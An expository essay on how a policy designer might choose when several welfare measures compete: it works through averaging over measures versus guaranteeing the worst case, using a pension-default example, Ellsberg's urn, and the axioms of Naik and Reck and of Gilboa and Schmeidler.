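# Choosing a policy when the right measure of welfare is unknown: averaging over measures or guaranteeing the worst case

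## Several measures of welfare and no agreed odds between them

Choosing a policy for other people's good requires a measure of how well off they will be under it. Welfare economics usually takes one such measure as given. But often several measures have a fair claim to be the right one, they favour different policies, and the designer (whoever chooses the policy, such as a government) has no defensible way to put odds on them. Most of the literature on this problem concerns two rules. Under the averaging rule, the designer attaches a weight to each measure and picks the policy with the highest weighted average score. Under the max-min rule, she scores each policy using the acceptable weighting least favourable to it, then picks the policy with the highest score.

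Company pensions are a good example of the problem. Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan, the 401(k), with a preset contribution rate that applies unless the worker chooses another. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) observe in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* that the preset rate strongly influences how much workers contribute. The possible causes they list are the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring (the preset number itself pulls people's judgement towards it).

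Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe such workers as behaving as if leaving the default had a cost. Suppose a different contribution rate would be worth $500 to a worker, but she keeps the default as if switching would cost her $800. If the full $800 is real, because she hates forms and would lose several evenings to them, she is right to stay, and an employer who makes her switch leaves her $300 worse off. If she simply never got round to thinking about it, and switching has no real cost, making her switch leaves her $500 better off. If she overestimates the effort and only $400 of the cost is real, making her switch leaves her $100 better off. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases. Goldin and Reck find it hard to conceive of a convincing empirical test for the share of the cost that is real, yet depending on that share, the best policy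 may be to make everyone choose or to set a default that few people will want to leave.

### Where rival measures come from

The pension case raises the question of whether a choice is a mistake or an unusual preference, and so does much of behavioural economics. Lottery players behave as if the jackpot were more likely than it is. They may misjudge the odds, or they may be paying partly for the dream of winning.

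Rival measures also arise when a person's choices depend on when she makes them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider someone who picks one option when the moment arrives but would have picked another a day earlier. One can argue that the earlier choice is the better guide to her welfare, because distance protects people from lapses of self-control. One can also argue that the later choice is better, because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar. Bernheim and Rangel think the pattern of choices cannot settle this, and it is difficult to see how it could, because both sides already agree on what the person chose.

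Tastes can also change permanently. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, come to love banking and succeed at it. Voorhoeve scores each possible life from 0 (the worst, in the person's own eyes) to 1 (the best). Paul the artist gives the successful banker's life 0.3, which means that he would be indifferent between that life and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the best life and a 70 per cent chance of the worst. Paul the banker gives the same life 1. Nobody has coerced or duped Paul, so there is no easy reason to reject the later score. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable. A designer who is unsure whether to use the artist's scores or the banker's may then have a third measure to consider.

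The choice of discount rate has the same effect on a larger scale. A benefit of 100 that arrives in fifty years is worth about 61 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, and less than 9 at 5 per cent. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, includes the discount rate in a social welfare function among the things planners are deeply uncertain about.

### Policies, measures and weights

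In all of these cases, x is a policy, including whatever people do in response to it, θ labels the candidate welfare measures, and u(x, θ) is the score of policy x on measure θ. A weighting ψ assigns each measure a nonnegative weight ψ(θ), and the weights sum to one. The average score of a policy is the sum, over all the measures, of ψ(θ) times u(x, θ). Averaging a 10 on one measure with a 2 on another assumes that a point means the same on both, which is far from obvious.

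*Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) uses essentially this set-up and allows more than one reading of the weights. ψ(θ) can be the probability that θ is the right measure, given what the designer knows, or an ethical judgment about how much that view of a person's good should count. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the reading matters a lot to anyone who wants to find out what the weights are.

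A designer who cannot defend any single weighting may still be able to rule some out. The weight set, Ψ, contains all the weightings she finds acceptable. With two measures, Ψ is a range. For example, she might accept any weight between 0.3 and 0.6 on the first measure, with the rest on the second. Ψ can be as small as a single weighting, in which case she can average, or it can include every weighting if she rules none out.

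Naik and Reck also assume that exactly one measure on the list is right. Some psychologists hold that people construct their preferences at the moment of choice, in which case there may be no true measure. Naik and Reck answer that this objection applies mainly to analysts who claim to know the true measure, and that it is a much weaker claim to suppose that one exists but is unknown, perhaps unknowable. Their answer seems fair, though it will not persuade someone who thinks no true measure exists. Such a person could still use the weights as ethical judgments.

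### Frames, and what choices alone can settle

In much of this literature, the scores come from the choices people make under different frames. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that changes what people choose but not what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel, who call frames "ancillary conditions", give as examples the time at which a person chooses, the label "status quo" on one of the options, the salience of a default, and an arbitrary number the person sees before choosing. Hunger is not a frame, because it changes what a meal is worth to the person.

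To tell frames from features of the options, Bernheim and Rangel ask what would happen if the person handed the decision to somebody else. A red car is still red when a planner picks it for her, so colour is a feature of the car. But "chosen by her, today" stops being true once the planner chooses, so it belongs to the circumstances of the choice. In Naik and Reck's more formal definition, if x is better for a person than y in one frame, it is better for her in all of them. An analyst cannot always use this definition to decide what to call a frame. If workers stick to a default because they prefer whatever the default is, then the default affects their welfare and is not a frame. A designer may therefore not know whether something counts as a frame.

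Naik and Reck suppose that a person chooses consistently within each frame. Her choices in each frame then yield a separate welfare measure, and θ can label the frames.

A designer can rank some policies without assigning weights to the measures. Bernheim and Rangel propose that x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. They prove that if every frame can occur with every menu, and the person's choices within each frame maximise some utility function, then x is better than y exactly when u(x, θ) is greater than u(y, θ) for every frame θ. Naik and Reck use a slightly weaker version, in which x dominates y if x is at least as good as y on every measure. This is the Pareto criterion, with one person's frames in place of different people.

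Dominance is hard to dispute, because a designer who follows it will not make a mistake, whichever measure on the list turns out to be right. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never rejects an option the person would choose ranks fewer pairs than theirs does.

The trouble with dominance is that it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Suppose a shopper's utility is y + d ln z, where y is the money she has left, z is the number of units she buys of some good at a price of 1, and d depends on an irrelevant number that the shopkeeper has shown her. She then buys exactly d units. If d can lie anywhere from 2 to 6, dominance rules out buying one unit (two would be better under every d) and rules out buying seven. It cannot rank the quantities from two to six, because she would choose each of them in some frame. Dominance can also never recommend a policy that only changes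 the frame. Bernheim and Rangel show this by comparing two payments with zero. The payment that would surely compensate a person for the change is never below zero, and the payment that would surely fall short is never above it. So an employer who can change only how the pension plan looks on the form can expect little help from dominance.

"Unranked" does not mean "equally good". If two policies were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better policy. When dominance leaves two policies unranked, a small improvement to one usually leaves them unranked, because the two measures still rank them in opposite orders.

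Bernheim and Rangel leave such pairs unranked, or let the analyst drop some choices from the evidence if she gives a reason, such as that the person was confused or manipulated. An analyst can reasonably take that position, but the designer still has to set a contribution rate, so she needs a way to trade a gain on one measure against a loss on another.

### An urn with thirty red balls

If the designer knew the odds on each measure, the trade would look like an ordinary gamble. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can assign numerical probabilities to the possibilities, from uncertainty, where we cannot. Many decision theorists doubted that the distinction affected behaviour, since people without statistics still place bets, and we can try to infer their probabilities from those bets.

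Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a case in which that cannot work. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if the ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. People very often pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

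No probabilities fit both choices. If red is the better bet in the first pair, red must be likelier than black. Then "red or yellow" must also be likelier than "black or yellow", since yellow adds the same probability to each, so the second choice should have been "red or yellow". The popular bets both have known chances of winning: 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The chance for black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance for "red or yellow" anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Someone who compared the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning would choose as most people do.

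Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and the word now commonly means uncertainty that one cannot express as a single probability distribution. The bettor knows enough to limit herself to distributions of the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over red, black and yellow, with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. But she has no good reason to settle on one of them, and a designer with a weight set is in the same position.

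Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical questions to people he knew, many of them decision theorists, and their answers varied. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the standard axioms. Others, including Leonard Savage, who had formulated those axioms, saw that they had violated them and stood by their choices. Careful people can therefore prefer known chances even on reflection. This does not settle whether they are right to do so, or whether a designer should adopt that preference on other people's behalf.

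The designer's unknown differs from the urn's because someone eventually draws a ball from the urn, whereas no such draw reveals the right welfare measure. Most work on policy under ambiguity concerns what a policy will cause. Manski's examples include how an infectious disease will spread and how far policing deters crime. In his simplest case there are two actions and two possible states of the world, and each action is better in one of the states. A planner who does not know the state cannot maximise welfare, because she does not know which action is better. The same reasoning applies if "measure" replaces "state". But evidence can bear on how a disease spreads, even if it seldom settles the question. Two people might agree on every consequence of a pension default, including each worker's contribution and the hours she spent on the forms, and still disagree about whether those hours should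 count against the policy.

### Three policies

The invented scores below rate three pension policies, P, Q and R, on two measures of welfare, A and B. Measure A treats workers' reluctance to leave a default contribution rate as a mistake, while B treats it as a real cost. Policy P makes every worker choose a rate, R sets a default that suits most workers, and Q falls somewhere between the two.

| Policy | Score on A | Score on B | Average at even weights | Lowest score |
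|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In each pair of policies, one does better on measure A and the other on measure B, so no policy dominates another. A designer who wants to rank them by average therefore needs weights for the two measures. With equal weights, P and R tie at 6, and Q comes last with 5.

Q does not have the highest average under any other weights either. Let w be the weight on A. The average score is 2 + 8w for P, 9 − 6w for R, and always 5 for Q. P beats Q when w is above 3/8, and R beats Q when w is below 2/3. Every possible weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so at least one of the two policies always beats Q. A designer who picks Q is in the same position as Ellsberg's bettors, because no single set of probabilities would give her choice the highest average.

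But Q scores 5 whichever measure is right, while P could score only 2 and R only 3. If the designer accepts every possible weighting of the measures, a policy's lowest possible average is its lowest score, because one of those weightings puts all the weight on the measure that gives that score. Q is therefore the best of the three for a designer who wants the highest guaranteed score. A designer who weights the measures evenly would choose P or R instead, since each averages one point more than Q.

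## The case for averaging over welfare measures

An employer who sets up a pension plan does not know how long her workers will live or what the stock market will do. The usual advice is to put a probability on each possibility and choose the plan with the best average result. Defenders of the averaging rule give the same advice about welfare measures, since the employer also does not know whether a worker's reluctance to leave the default reflects a real burden or a mistake.

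For the worker in the earlier example, a forced switch is worth $500, $100 or −$300, depending on whether none, half or all of her apparent cost is real. With equal weights on the three possibilities, the average is $100, so the employer should make her switch. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is −$60, so the employer should not.

The average is easy to compute, but using it needs an argument, because the employer could instead follow the most likely measure or consider only the measure on which a policy does worst.

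### Deriving the average

Naik and Reck derive the averaging rule from conditions on how the designer ranks policies. They begin with conditions that most people would accept. Her ranking is transitive and complete, so she can compare any two policies. It respects dominance and is continuous, so a tiny change to a policy cannot reverse a strict preference. Finally, there is some good, such as money, of which more is better on every measure.

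These conditions already imply that only the scores matter. Suppose two policies have equal scores on every measure, but the designer prefers one, perhaps because it is traditional. Now suppose the other policy comes with a very small amount of extra money. By continuity, she still prefers the traditional one. But the other policy is now better on every measure, so her preference violates dominance. Naik and Reck take this argument from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who made it about the welfare of different people.

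The designer must therefore rank policies by some function of their scores that never falls when a score rises. Both the average and the lowest score are such functions. To single out the average, Naik and Reck ask her to rank policies paired with weightings, such as "P, with weight 0.7 on measure A" and "P, with weight 0.2 on measure A". They treat each pair as a lottery whose possible outcomes are "P, and A is right" and "P, and B is right".

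The extra condition is independence. If the designer likes one lottery at least as much as another, she must still do so after mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with the same third lottery. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a slightly stricter form of dominance, independence lets Naik and Reck apply the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The designer must rank policies by

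w(x; ψ) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ),

where the sum runs over all the measures. Conversely, anyone who ranks policies this way satisfies the conditions. The scores u(x, θ) order policies just as each measure does, and the designer's ranking fixes them up to a choice of unit and zero that all the measures share.

Naik and Reck state independence only for lotteries that involve the same policy, which is too weak for their derivation. Suppose there are two measures, A and B, and a designer gives A the square of its official weight and B the remainder. She would satisfy every condition as they state it, but no set of scores would make her ranking fit the formula. Their proof uses the standard axiom, which also covers mixtures of different policies, so a defender of averaging needs to defend that stronger version.

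The theorem also takes the weights as given. And although it guarantees that suitable scores exist, it provides no way to find them.

### What independence forbids

Suppose a regulator will toss a coin. If it lands tails, the employer must adopt policy R from the earlier table. If it lands heads, she can adopt P or Q, but she must commit to one before the toss. Tails leads to R whatever she does, so it seems that only heads should affect her decision. She should then commit to whichever of P and Q she prefers, as independence requires.

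A designer who ranks policies by their lowest score can violate it. She prefers Q to P, because Q's lowest score is 5 and P's is 2. Now suppose she scores each plan on each measure by averaging over the coin toss. "P on heads, R on tails" scores 6.5 on A and 5.5 on B. "Q on heads, R on tails" scores 4 on A and 7 on B. The lowest scores are 5.5 and 4, so she commits to the first plan. If the coin lands heads, she will wish she had committed to the second, though she has learned nothing about her workers or about welfare.

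A designer who averages over the measures with equal weights does not have this problem. She prefers P to Q by 6 to 5 and the plan containing P by 6 to 5.5, so she still wants to carry out her plan when the coin lands heads.

Independence also has a consequence that is easier to doubt, which is that tossing a coin between two equally good policies must be exactly as good as adopting either. P does badly on B and R does fairly badly on A, so a coin toss between them is a kind of insurance against picking the wrong measure. An averaging designer who is indifferent between P and R places no value on that insurance, so someone who thinks it is worth having will reject independence.

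### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for averaging over people, rather than over measures. In it, an observer must choose between two societies without knowing who she will be in either. She has an equal chance of being each member, and she would take on that person's tastes and circumstances. If her choices between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, she will choose the society with the higher expected utility. Since her chances are equal, that is the society with the higher average utility.

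The argument also applies to a single person. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) observe in *Decision under normative uncertainty* that uncertainty about value is formally comparable to uncertainty about who one will turn out to be. Naik and Reck imagine the person choosing a policy for herself without knowing which measure of her good is right. If she satisfies the axioms, she will maximise a weighted average of the measures. A designer who respects her preferences over these lotteries must do the same, and cannot use the max-min rule.

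The two cases differ, however, and Naik and Reck themselves call the assumption about the person's preferences controversial.

The argument for averaging may fail for two reasons. First, a person behind the veil of ignorance might care most about the worst case and give up a great deal in other cases to improve it, as John Rawls thought she should. Second, some of the behaviour in dispute departs from expected utility. If lottery players' overweighting of the jackpot might reflect a genuine preference, the designer cannot assume that their true preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so the argument fails where she needs it.

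The weights are also harder to justify for measures than for people. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being each person because each person counts once, but there is no natural way to count measures. Suppose the employer gives A and B equal weight, so that P and R tie at 6. She then notices that B has two versions, which differ in some detail but give these three policies the same scores. If she gives all three measures equal weight, A's weight falls from a half to a third. P's average drops to about 4.7 and R's rises to 7, although the policies haven't changed.

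### Expected choiceworthiness

Moral philosophers have proposed much the same rule for choosing when one does not know which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. One multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Replacing moral theories with welfare measures gives the averaging rule.

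MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against two rivals to averaging that also use probabilities. Under "My Favorite Theory", people follow the theory they find most likely, and under "My Favorite Option", they choose the option most likely to be right. Suppose measure A has weight 0.6 and measure B has weight 0.4, and the employer can choose between a policy that scores 6 on A and 0 on B and a policy that scores 5 on A and 9 on B. Both rivals favour the first policy because it is better on the more likely measure, although it is only one point better on A and nine points worse on B. Its average is 3.6, against 6.6 for the second policy.

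MacAskill and Ord conclude that both the probabilities of the theories and the sizes of the gains and losses should count. This is persuasive against the two rivals, but it does not establish that averaging is right, since many other formulas use both kinds of information. They therefore argue separately for averaging.

Moral philosophy's support for averaging is also conditional. Some moral theories rank options without specifying how much better one is than another, so there is nothing to average. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right procedure depends on how much information each theory provides, and they draw on voting theory when it provides little. A welfare measure that ranked contribution rates without scoring them would raise the same problem.

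### Attitudes to normative risk

Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that uncertainty about value is just like uncertainty about facts. In their example, a public health institution could know everything about the effects of a compulsory vaccine and still be unsure how to weigh better health against the wishes of people who do not want it. They also argue that one cannot simply add "measure A is right" to the list of possible states of the world, because a state in standard decision theory leaves open how good each consequence is, whereas this one would specify it.

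None of this prevents averaging, but it raises the question of how to treat risk. In a 2018 version of their paper, Dietrich and Jabarian show that the ordinary expected-value rule's attitude to empirical risk matches that of the competing measures, but the rule is always neutral towards normative risk, meaning the risk of using the wrong measure.

Averaging over measures can discount a risk about outcomes but not an equal risk about which measure is right, which is odd when every measure is risk-averse. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to measures A and B, and both assign a value of only 4 to an even chance of 16 or 0. One policy offers that gamble, and each outcome has the same value on A as on B, so the policy's expected value is 4. Another policy has a certain outcome, worth 16 on A and 0 on B, so its expected value is 8. The employer faces an even chance of 16 or 0 with either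 policy, but averaging discounts only the first.

Dietrich and Jabarian describe three alternatives, all based on expectations. One is neutral to both kinds of risk, and another is neutral only to empirical risk. The third, which they defend with conditions, takes its attitude to both kinds of risk from the measures. It would value both policies in the example at 4.

How far this counts against the averaging rule depends on what the scores represent. In Naik and Reck's theorem, the scores reflect how the designer trades off a gain on one measure against a loss on another, so they include any aversion to normative risk. If the scores are in dollars or some other ready-made metric, the designer may need to transform them before averaging.

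### Averaging with caution

Let v(x, θ) be such a metric. Naik and Reck show that if v and u agree on all comparisons of level, including those between different measures, then the designer ranks policies by the weighted average of ω(v) for some increasing function ω. If ω is concave, each extra point of v is worth less than the one before, so a loss on one measure outweighs an equal gain on another. Naik and Reck call this paternalistic risk aversion. When v is in dollars, the reason for it is that an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already well off.

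They give particular attention to the functions v^(1−η)/(1−η), or log v when η = 1. A higher η means more caution. The function is linear at η = 0 and equals −1/v at η = 2. The table applies three of these functions to the pension policies, with equal weight on the two measures. Each number is the score that, if given by both measures, would be exactly as good as the policy.

| Function | P | Q | R | Choice |
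|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 6 | 5 | 6 | P or R |
| ln v | 4.5 | 5 | 5.2 | R |
| −1/v | 3.3 | 5 | 4.5 | Q |

The logarithm breaks the tie in favour of R, whose scores of 3 and 9 are closer together than P's 10 and 2. With −1/v, the designer chooses Q, which scores 5 on both measures. Q overtakes R when η reaches about 1.26. No weighting of the original scores makes Q the best policy, but a designer who averages can choose it if she transforms the scores first.

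An approximation makes the role of disagreement explicit. Let m be the weighted average of v, and let Var be its variance across the measures, which is the weighted average of the squared distances from m. Expanding ω around m gives

w ≈ ω(m) + ½ ω″(m) Var.

The first-order term vanishes because the distances above and below m cancel. For a concave function, ω″ is negative, so variance counts against a policy. With two measures, the variance is ψ(1 − ψ)V², where ψ is the weight on one of them and V is the disagreement, the gap between the policy's two scores. P has a gap of 8 and R a gap of 6, so at even weights their variances are 16 and 9. With the logarithm, the penalty is about 0.22 for P and 0.13 for R. The penalty shrinks as the designer becomes surer of either measure and disappears when she is certain.

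The approximation is less accurate when the scores are far apart. For −1/v, it gives P a value of −0.24 when the exact value is −0.30, though it still ranks the three policies correctly. More seriously, these functions require scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change how a linear average ranks the policies, but the designer who uses −1/v would then choose R instead of Q.

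### Are the weights arbitrary?

The most common complaint about averaging is that the designer has no good reason to choose one weighting over another. With the original scores, she should choose R if A's weight is 0.49 and P if it is 0.51. Few people could defend a difference of 0.02 in how much they trust a theory of welfare. An employer who already wants P can easily settle on 0.51. Manski warns that economists sometimes specify welfare functions to justify the policies they favour, and a designer could choose weights for the same reason.

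Sometimes the exact weight makes no difference. R has the highest average for every weight on A between 0.3 and 0.45, so if the employer accepts any weight in that range, R is the best choice. Caution can also help by making the choice less sensitive near even weights. With −1/v, Q is the best of the three policies for any weight on A between 0.4 and 0.75, so tiny changes around even weights no longer change the best policy. But a range of acceptable weights will often include a point where the best policy changes.

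The Bayesian reply is that she cannot avoid the trade-off by refusing to name a weight. If she chooses P over R, she acts as if A deserved a weight of at least a half, and if she chooses R, a weight of at most a half. Keeping the existing policy is also a choice. Naik and Reck note that one can infer weights from actual policies in the same way. An employer who deliberately sets an unattractive default, so that everyone has to opt out, acts as if the cost of opting out deserved almost no weight. If she states her weights, other people can at least argue with them, and researchers can try to estimate better ones.

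This reply is right about any single choice, but it does not show that one weighting must explain all of them. An employer who would choose Q over P and also Q over R makes a trade-off each time, but no single weighting of the original scores fits both choices. A Bayesian could suggest that she is averaging transformed scores, such as −1/v, which would allow both choices. If she denies this and says she simply wants a guarantee, the Bayesian must argue instead from independence, and from the regret of the employer who commits to P and then sees the coin land heads.

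## The case for guaranteeing the worst case

An employer who cannot defend any particular weights has a reason to want a guarantee. Suppose she gives measure A a weight of 0.7. Policy P then averages 7.6, but at a weight of 0.3 it would average only 4.4, so the 7.6 depends heavily on a weight she cannot defend. She can promise policy Q's score of 5 without choosing any weights.

Defenders of the max-min rule conclude that a designer with no defensible weights should choose the policy with the highest floor rather than act as if she had such weights. If each trustee of the pension plan favours a different weighting from the weight set, they will disagree about P's average, but they can still agree on its floor, and none of them will put any policy's average below its floor. The statistician Abraham Wald took a similar view of statistical problems in 1950. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin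 Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote him as calling a minimax solution (the one with the smallest worst-case loss) reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

A guaranteed minimum is worth having, but a designer who compares policies only by their guaranteed minimums ignores how well they do under the other measures. She needs to justify ignoring this, just as the averaging designer needed to justify using the average.

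### What replaces independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem. They suggest that the bettor has too little information to settle on one probability, so she considers several and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility under any of them.

Their theorem gives the conditions under which a person chooses this way. Most are familiar from the averaging rule: her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, it respects dominance, and she is not indifferent among all policies. Two conditions about mixtures replace independence. A mixture of two policies is a lottery between them, and its score on each measure is the average of their scores on that measure, weighted by the chance of each policy.

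Certainty independence keeps part of the old condition. If the designer prefers one policy to another, she must still prefer it after mixing each, in the same proportions, with a third policy that has the same score on every measure. Suppose she goes by the lowest score and so prefers Q to P. If the third policy scores 4 on both measures, an even mixture of it with P scores 7 and 3, and one with Q scores 4.5 on both, so she still prefers the mixture with Q. Mixing with R reversed her preference because R is strong on measure B, where P is weak. A policy that scores 4 on both measures can't make up for P's weakness in that way.

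The other condition, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good policies to be at least as good as either. If P scored 3 on B instead of 2, its lowest score would equal R's. An even mixture of the two would score 6.5 on A and 6 on B, raising the lowest score from 3 to 6, so a designer who cares about the lowest score would prefer the mixture. A designer who averages over measures also satisfies this condition, but she never considers the mixture strictly better.

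Gilboa and Schmeidler give two reasons for weakening independence to certainty independence. The first is that people can picture a mixture with a constant outcome more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, so they are less likely to reverse their preferences. The second is that full independence ignores hedging. The first reason leads us to expect certainty independence in people's behaviour, but it doesn't tell a designer what she ought to do. The hedging reason is the relevant one here, and its strength depends on the case for hedging between welfare measures.

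Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof constructs the set of weightings. Among policies that each score the same on every measure, certainty independence is ordinary independence, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies a scale for the scores. Every other policy is exactly as good as some constant score, called its value. By certainty independence, adding a point to all of a policy's scores adds a point to its value, and doubling its scores doubles its value. By uncertainty aversion, the value of an even mixture of two policies is at least the average of their values. They prove that for each policy there is a weighting under which its average score equals its value and no other policy's average score is below its own value. The set consists of these weightings, so a policy's value is its lowest average score over the set.

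Naik and Reck adapt the theorem to welfare measures. Their designer ranks policies by

w(x) = min over ψ in Ψ of Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ),

where the weight set Ψ is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every weighting between any two of its members.

As with independence, they state the conditions only for mixtures that involve a single policy. These conditions are too weak, because a designer who ranked policies by their *highest* score would also satisfy them. A defender of the max-min rule therefore needs the original conditions, which cover mixtures of different policies. She also needs scores that are comparable across measures, since "the same score on every measure" is otherwise meaningless.

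The employer starts with the weightings she finds acceptable and looks at the worst of them, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler start with preferences and derive a set of weightings from them. Nehring (2016) argues that a theorem of this kind only redescribes behaviour in a convenient form, and cannot by itself reveal what lies behind it. Someone could satisfy all the conditions without regarding the weightings in the derived set as the plausible ones. So the theorem shows that choosing by floors is coherent, but the employer must still explain why the set in the formula should consist of the weightings she finds acceptable.

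### How large a weight set?

Naik and Reck describe two ways to choose Ψ. In the first, the designer lists the measures she considers relevant and accepts every weighting of them. A policy's lowest average is then its lowest score on any relevant measure. This suits a designer who has no principled reason to prefer one weighting to another. She still has to decide which measures to list, much as Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst drop some choices from the evidence.

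The other way comes from robust control, a branch of engineering and economics concerned with policies that work tolerably well even if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. The designer starts with a best guess at the weights and allows for every weighting within some distance of it. This suits someone who estimated the weights with a statistical model she doesn't entirely trust.

Suppose the employer's best guess is a weight of 0.7 on measure A. The table shows each pension policy's lowest average as she accepts a wider range of weights around that guess.

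| Weights on A she accepts | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 only | 7.6 | 5 | 4.8 | P |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6.8 | 5 | 4.2 | P |
| 0.4 to 1 | 5.2 | 5 | 3 | P |
| 0.3 to 1 | 4.4 | 5 | 3 | Q |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Q |

P does poorly on B, so its worst weighting is always the one in the set with the least weight on A. P beats Q unless the set includes a weight on A below 3/8. The employer can therefore be quite unsure of her best guess and still choose the same policy as she would by averaging.

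A wider range can reflect either less information or more caution, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) note in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. One employer might accept weights from 0.3 to 1 because she knows little about why workers stick to defaults. Another might know a good deal but accept the same range because she dislikes any chance of a bad result. Both would choose Q, and an observer couldn't tell from their choices which was ignorant and which was cautious.

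### Lotteries and the least favourable weights

The employer may be able to do better than Q by choosing at random. If she adopts P with probability 3/7 and R with probability 4/7, the expected score on A is 3/7 × 10 + 4/7 × 3 = 6, and on B it is 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 9 = 6. The lottery guarantees an expected score of 6, while Q guarantees 5.

No lottery over the three policies can guarantee an average above 6. At even weights, P and R both average 6 and Q averages 5, so every lottery over them averages at most 6, and its lowest average across all weights can't be higher. Even weights are also the least favourable weights, meaning those at which the designer's best achievable average is lowest. This is because P averages above 6 when A gets more weight, and R does when A gets less.

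This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for games between two players with opposed interests. Imagine that an opponent picks the weights in order to keep the employer's average low. If she moves first, she gets the highest floor:

max over x of min over ψ of Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ).

If the opponent moves first, she can pick the best policy for the weights she sees, so she gets

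min over ψ of max over x of Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ).

She never does worse by moving second, so the second number is always at least as high as the first. The numbers are 5 and 6 without lotteries, and both are 6 with them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Minimax Procedures* gives the theorem for finite games, in which least favourable weights always exist and the max-min choice maximises the average under them.

The theorem can fail if either side has gaps in its options. The employer's options have gaps when she can't randomise. The weight set has gaps if, for instance, she accepts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on A but nothing in between. In that case the best lottery still guarantees 6, but an opponent would have to choose either 0.2, at which R averages 7.8, or 0.8, at which P averages 8.4. Adding all the weights between 0.2 and 0.8 closes this gap without changing any policy's floor, because a policy's average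 is always lowest at one end of the range. Assuming that the weight set is convex therefore does no harm.

In *Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems*, Delatte (2026) proves that for infinite sets of options, under fairly general conditions, the two numbers are equal and a max-min rule exists, but least favourable weights may not exist. For example, they don't exist when estimating the mean of a normal distribution if that mean could be any real number. A designer with a finite list of measures and a closed weight set avoids this problem.

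Even weights don't determine what an employer chooses if she uses the max-min rule and can randomise, though a Bayesian might take the theorem to suggest that she has such weights. An averaging employer with even weights could make the same choice, but could equally choose P, R or any other lottery between them, because they all average 6. Only the lottery with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7 guarantees 6. Delatte notes more generally that a max-min rule is optimal against the least favourable weights, but other rules may be too.

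The weights also depend on which policies are available. If P scored 20 on A instead of 10, the least favourable weight on A would drop from 1/2 to 7/24, though the employer would have learned nothing about whether A is the right measure. Such a weight is hard to interpret as her opinion of A. The exception is when the same measure is worst for every policy, because the least favourable weights can then stay the same.

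The guarantee of 6 also depends on taking expected values first and then finding the lowest. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, call this the ex ante method and distinguish it from the ex post method, which finds the lowest values first and then takes their expected value. They apply the two methods to different people's incomes, but the distinction also applies to different measures of welfare. The lottery between P and R is worth 6 ex ante but only 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 3, or about 2.6, ex post, so Q is better under the ex post method.

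For welfare measures, the ex ante method seems right before the draw. The ex post figure combines P's score on B with R's score on A, as though the draw could change which measure is correct. The expected score is 6 whether A or B is correct. After the draw, though, the employer has either P or R and is no longer guaranteed 6, so she may wish she could undo the lottery.

### Rawls's difference principle

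John Rawls reached the same formula by thinking about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society if no one knew their own class, status or natural abilities. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning equal odds to each place in society, and would judge principles by the worst place they might occupy. He thought they would therefore adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

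Mongin and Pivato point out that Rawls also defends the principle directly, as a view about fairness, without the veil of ignorance. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion then becomes aversion to inequality. If two distributions of income are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good, because mixing evens out some of the differences. In Mongin and Pivato's version, certainty independence becomes the requirement that the ranking stay the same when the units change, say from dollars to euros, and when the same amount is added to everyone's income.

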